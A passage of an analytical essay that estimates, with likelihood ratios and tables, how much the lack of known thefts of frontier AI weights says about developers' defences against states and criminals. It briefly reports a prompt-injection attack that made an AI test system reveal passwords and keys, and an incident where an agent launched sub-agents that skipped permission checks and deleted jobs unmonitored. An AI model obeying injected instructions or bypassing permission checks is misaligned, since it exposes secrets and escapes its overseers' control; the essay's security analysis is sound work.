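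Fuchs's role came to light through codebreaking instead. In the late summer of 1949, American codebreakers working on wartime Soviet telegrams linked one of them to a paper he had written. The telegrams were too secret to use in court, so British investigators needed a confession, and Fuchs gave them one in January 1950. His arrest the next month made the espionage public, more than four years after he had handed over the design. Books described the codebreaking in the 1980s, but the US government did not release the decoded telegrams until 1995. Soviet scientists acknowledged in the early 1990s that their first bomb had copied the American one.

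A leak from the thief's side (*l*) exposed the theft. The rival's progress (*g*) added little beyond some urgency, even though a nuclear test is far more visible than the secret use of an AI model. The test scattered physical evidence over thousands of miles, and American planes were already looking for it. A government that runs a stolen model on its own servers leaves no comparable evidence in the air.

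### An estimate

The figures below are judgments of the probability that each use would make a theft publicly known by early December 2026, through what outsiders could see or test. They include cases where a developer recognises its own model in a rival's product and announces it, because the earlier estimate of detection (*d*) was based on intruders and logs.

| What the thief does with the weights | Share of thefts | Low | Central | High |
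|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves or publishes the model | 3% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Builds it into another product | 7% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Uses it to train other models | 25% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Runs it only inside a government | 65% | 0% | 0.5% | 2% |
| All uses (*g*) | 100% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

The central figure for a publicly served model is only 50% because the developer would have to suspect the model, test it and publish the result, and the company serving it could deny everything, as Huawei did. The figure for training other models is low because distillation is an easy alternative explanation. The two open uses contribute about 70% of the central estimate, although they account for only a tenth of thefts.

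The shares are as uncertain as the chances of exposure. If a fifth of thieves used the model openly instead of a tenth, in the same proportions, the central estimate for *g* would rise from 4% to about 6%. A reasonable range for *g* is therefore 1 to 10%.

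## How far the clean record should raise confidence

The estimates for the separate steps can now go into the formula for the likelihood ratio. The calculation starts from an assumed 20% chance that a leading developer's defences are resistant. This figure suits someone who thinks that most companies would fail to keep out a capable state, but who has not yet looked at a review of any particular developer. In every case below, a serious attempt succeeds against resistant defences 10% of the time (*s_R* = 0.1).

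| Case | Chance of a serious attempt (*a*) | Success against vulnerable defences (*s_V*) | Chance of becoming public (*k*) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 21.5% |
| Earlier central estimates | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 31.5% |

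The cautious, middle and generous cases are illustrations. In the middle case, a developer would notice 40% of thefts (*d*), and 30% of those would then become public (*r*). Leaks would reveal 10% of thefts (*l*), and a rival's progress would reveal 5% (*g*). Together these make *k* about 25%. The central estimates from the earlier sections were slightly lower and make *k* about 20%, but they came with a higher chance of an attempt, so the result is almost the same.

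The cautious case sets *a* at 30%, which is below the 40 to 85% range for an attempt on any developer but well within the range for one particular developer. The generous case assumes more than the evidence supports. Even with all four routes to publicity at the top of their ranges, *k* is only 46%. With that value, an 85% chance of an attempt, and *s_V* still at 0.9, confidence is 27% instead of the generous case's 31.5%.

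Someone who began with 20% confidence in resistance should therefore end at about 21 or 22%. In the middle case, the odds against resistance fall from 4:1 to 3.6:1. The gain is smaller if weakly defended developers are also worse at noticing thefts. If *k* were 15% for a vulnerable developer and 35% for a resistant one, confidence would rise only to 20.7%.

The analysis so far covers serious attempts in general. For top-priority operations, the central estimate was 20%. The ratio can't exceed 1.05 when *k* is 25%, so the clean record raises that estimate by less than one percentage point.

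### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Confidence | High value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against resistant defences (*s_R*) | 0% | 21.7% | 30% | 21.1% |
| Success against vulnerable defences (*s_V*) | 60% | 21.1% | 95% | 21.9% |
| Chance of an attempt (*a*) | 20% | 20.6% | 85% | 22.8% |
| Chance of becoming public (*k*) | 5% | 20.3% | 46% | 23.0% |
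| Starting confidence | 10% | 10.9% | 40% | 42.2% |

The success rates for theft attempts against vulnerable and resistant defences have little effect on the result. Even if every attempt succeeded against vulnerable defences and none succeeded against resistant ones, confidence that developers can resist states would reach only 22.2%, because there is a 50% chance that no state attempted a theft and a 75% chance that a successful theft would have stayed secret.

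The formula uses *a* and *k* only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. But *a* can at most double from 50%, while *k* could quadruple from 25%. Secrecy therefore weakens the clean record as evidence more than doubt about whether states have tried does. If every theft became public and *a* stayed at 50%, confidence would be 28%.

Confidence that developers can resist states depends far more on where a person starts than on the absence of known thefts. Two people who start at 10% and 40% each rise by only one or two points and end about 31 points apart. To settle their disagreement, they should discuss the defences themselves.

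### What the same silence says about criminals

Suppose ten criminal groups have each tried once to steal weights. Each attempt would have a 30% chance of success if the defences were too weak for criminals and a 2% chance if they were adequate, and the public would learn of 90% of the successes. The chance of no known theft is then (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)^10, or about 4%, with weak defences and (1 − 0.02 × 0.9)^10, or about 83%, with adequate ones. The likelihood ratio is about 19, which would raise someone's confidence that the defences are adequate against criminals from 20% to 83%.

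The absence of known thefts is so much more informative about criminals than about states because criminals make more attempts and need publicity for extortion. The exact ratio is uncertain, since nobody knows how many gangs have tried. With ten attempts and the 70% chance of publicity supposed earlier for criminals, the ratio falls to about 9, still far above any of the ratios for states.

Recent cases make the assumptions believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how extortionists, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and then posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. That is about half the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, so criminals can move files on this scale.

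The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal or criminal group that robbed hotel-booking and financial platforms before turning to AI. The attacker hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated test system would process, and the system revealed its passwords and keys. Attacks using similar techniques on about thirty AI companies followed within about four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The aim was to use the model through someone else's account, not to steal its weights. Still, the case shows that criminals now deliberately pursue frontier models, and that the public can learn of their failures as well as their successes.

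No state service has a comparable record of failed attempts to steal weights. Such a record would be some evidence of how the defences had performed.

### What reviewers and Anthropic say about the defences

Evidence about the defences does not depend on whether a spy tried to steal weights or whether anyone admitted to a theft. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, as Faisal notes. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

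Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen believes better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why competing companies have not already adopted all of them.

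Anthropic disputes how the newspaper described the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but the lack of access could have skewed the ratings in either direction. They may be too low because outsiders can't credit a company for controls it keeps secret, or too high because outsiders can't see hidden weaknesses.

Anthropic agrees with the reviewers on the main point. Its February 2026 risk report listed three kinds of attacker that the protections for its stronger models were not meant to stop. The first was state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, whether through new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider. The second was about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The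 third was sophisticated insiders, including anybody with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and these state programmes would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

The first of these exclusions is almost the definition of a serious attempt, so Anthropic has in effect said that it does not promise resistance in the sense used here.

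Anthropic's August risk report again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day methods. According to Faisal's blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of protecting against these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to get there. The published version lists ten security controls but blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell how well the ten work.

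A control built to stop criminals will sometimes stop a spy too, so "out of scope" does not mean that a state would always win. Still, Anthropic sells its models to banks and governments and gains little by making its security look worse than it is, so its admission is more credible than a reassurance would be. The admission was not very damaging, though, because Anthropic could add that its rivals were no better.

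That addition is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic can't inspect their controls. The reported ratings cover OpenAI but not Google, so there is less evidence about Google.

Companies can also underestimate their own risks. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", after finding that the earlier analysis had left out its contractor platforms. The rating concerned misuse, not theft, but the revision shows that a company's assessment can miss parts of its systems that the company didn't think to examine.

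One incident in the August report took place on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nothing was monitoring the agents, so Anthropic found out from the deletions. It might not have noticed an agent that read files instead of deleting jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

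### Why the reviews outweigh the clean record

Suppose reviewers would rate 80% of vulnerable developers and 20% of resistant ones at SL3 or below. Such a rating is then four times as likely for a vulnerable developer as for a resistant one, and it lowers confidence in the defences from 20% to about 6%. Adding the clean record, at the middle case's ratio of 1.10, raises that confidence by half a percentage point.

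The reviews don't have to be very accurate to outweigh the clean record. If they gave the low rating to 70% of vulnerable developers and 40% of resistant ones, a low rating would still lower confidence from 20% to 12.5%. For the clean record to cancel a low rating, reviewers would have to give one to 73% of resistant developers and 80% of vulnerable ones. Such reviews would barely distinguish the two groups, so companies would seem to have little reason to pay for them.

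Anthropic's scope statements support the low rating, but they should not count as fully independent evidence. The reviewers may have relied on them, and the review and the statements describe the same controls.

Tests have the same advantage as reviews. Hacktron broke into OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Somebody certainly tried, and the attackers reported the result themselves, so *a* and *k* in the formula were both 1. This is why one small break-in can reveal more than several years without news. However, this break-in concerned code, not weights.

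Attacks on other well-guarded organisations also bear on the starting estimate. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of 4 December that hackers with suspected links to China had breached several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Agencies that spend much of their effort on foreign spies could not keep these hackers out, so it would be surprising if a young company could do so reliably. The comparison is loose, because a government agency runs many old systems, while a developer can concentrate on protecting a few very large files.

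### Why past quiet says little about next year

If there is a 60% chance of a serious attempt to steal a developer's weights in 2027, and its defences stay as they are, someone who was 20% confident in those defences would put the chance of a theft that year at 39.6%. Taking the clean record into account, as in the middle case, lowers that estimate to 39.0%. In practice, the defences, the attackers and the value of the weights will all change.

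The incentive to steal model weights is growing quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that was stronger than those it had released, and it had no plans to offer it to customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could not rent or distil such a model, so it would have to steal it. For other models, theft is becoming relatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation less useful, a trend that Anthropic named in its August report.

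Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, describes it as plausible that AI will fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Banerjee thought this kind of ability would make stealing an unreleased model worthwhile. The roadmap's target date for a major hardening of the company's internal systems is 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, the most valuable models yet will exist for some months before the company finishes the improvements meant to protect them.

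Attackers' tools are improving too. The hackers in the *New York Times* report used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets its users target many organisations at once. According to Anthropic's September threat report, a Russian espionage operation had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. This makes alarms that rely on recognising known programs less useful.

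Another group in the same report, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, ran AI agents that searched around the clock for unknown flaws, or zero-days, in network equipment. One of its systems found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The BRICKSTORM intruders hid in this general kind of equipment. In February, Anthropic counted only about ten non-state groups able to build new attacks from zero-days, and cheap automated searches could make that number much larger. The Changsha group used ordinary Claude models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models, so its results understate what the best models could do for an attacker.

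Defences have also changed, mostly for the better. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic has built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, and it plans to soon move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. But it is also building its own data centres and using computers from more suppliers, some with weaker security than others, which gives an intruder more places to try. Its roadmap says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

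The absence of a known theft in 2024 is no evidence about controls that a developer installed in 2026. Reviewers can examine new controls within weeks, but years would have to pass without a known theft before the clean record was even modest evidence about them.

The clean record also covers developers with very different security. A known theft from SpaceX's AI business would end the record without showing that Google was vulnerable. For the same reason, the lack of any known theft from OpenAI is only weak evidence that Google is secure.

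### The case for taking the record more seriously

A defender of the record could object that the middle case wrongly assumes a single attempt. Several states have capable intelligence services and several developers are worth targeting, so there may have been many attempts by now. AI companies are also bad at keeping secrets. The theft of OpenAI's internal messages and the private forum's access to Mythos both became public. A state that stole weights would have to keep the theft secret for years and avoid any use of the model that outsiders might recognise. If the defences were as poor as the critics believe, states should have stolen weights repeatedly, and at least one theft should have become known.

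This argument's arithmetic is correct. With the middle case's success rates and *k* at 25%, each further attempt without a known theft multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.975/0.8, or about 1.22. Seven such attempts would make the ratio 4 and raise confidence from 20% to 50%.

But there is little reason to think there have been seven attempts. The earlier central estimate of a 60% chance of at least one serious attempt implies an average of only about 0.9 attempts, if attempts are independent. Half of the expected attempts fall in 2026, so the record covers less exposure than its length in years suggests, and any recent thefts have had little time to become public.

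The ratio of 4 also depends on each of the seven attempts giving the public a separate chance to find out. A developer's poor logs or cautious lawyers may hide every theft from it. In the extreme case, there is a 25% chance that all successful thefts become public and a 75% chance that none does. Seven attempts without a known theft then give a ratio of only 1.16, which is less than a single extra attempt adds when the chances are independent. The true ratio is probably between 1.16 and 4, but nobody has the data to say where. The same extreme assumption would reduce the ratio for criminals from 19 to about 7, so the absence of known thefts by criminals would still be informative.

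The leaks are a poor guide for the same reason. Many OpenAI employees knew about the stolen messages, and all the members of a forum knew about the access to Mythos. A foreign service that copied a model without the developer noticing would not have told any of these people.

The clean record counts against frequent theft. If ten independent thefts had taken place, each with a 25% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be publicly known is less than 6%. Anyone who believes that many intelligence services routinely copy every new model has to explain why none of those operations has become public. The record is much easier to reconcile with theft by one service that has a single well-hidden way in.

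### The case for assuming that the weights are already gone

Others start from the companies' weaknesses and conclude that states must already have the weights. Expert warnings have supported this view for years. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and The Washington Times (2024) summarised its findings by calling security at some top labs "pitiful". A secret theft looks quite likely, because states have a strong motive, defences are at or below SL3, and there is a good chance that nobody would notice the theft or disclose it.

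The worry is reasonable, and we can quantify it using the same cases. Before accounting for the absence of any publicly known theft, the chance of a theft is *a* multiplied by the average success rate, with the rate against a vulnerable developer weighted 80% and the rate against a resistant one 20%.

| Case | Chance of a theft, before considering the silence | Chance of a secret theft, after considering it |
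|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 17% | 16% |
| Middle | 33% | 27% |
| Earlier central estimates | 40% | 34% |
| Generous | 67% | 44% |

The clean record raises confidence in the defences most in the generous case, which assumes that states almost certainly tried to steal weights and that vulnerable defences nearly always failed. The same assumptions give this case the highest remaining chance of a secret theft, because thefts would be common and many would stay hidden even if most came out.

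In the middle case, taking the reviews into account raises the chance of a secret theft from 27% to about 31%. That is high enough for a government to plan for the possibility, for example by working out what a rival could do with last year's best model and no safeguards, but far too low to assume that a theft has happened.

Assuming that a secret theft has already happened could also do harm. A developer that believed its weights were gone might see little point in paying to guard them, even though each new model gives a thief something new to take and makes the old copies much less valuable. Politicians might use an imagined theft to justify removing safeguards at home, arguing that a rival state already has the same model without them.

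The absence of a publicly known theft cannot raise the estimated chance that one has happened, though people who hold this view sometimes treat it as further support. In the middle case, it lowers the estimate from 33% to 27%. If spies always escaped detection, the estimate would stay at 33%.

If, however, a developer told investors every quarter that it knew of no theft of its weights and then dropped the sentence without explanation, the omission would be some evidence of trouble, because a company with nothing to report would probably have kept the sentence.
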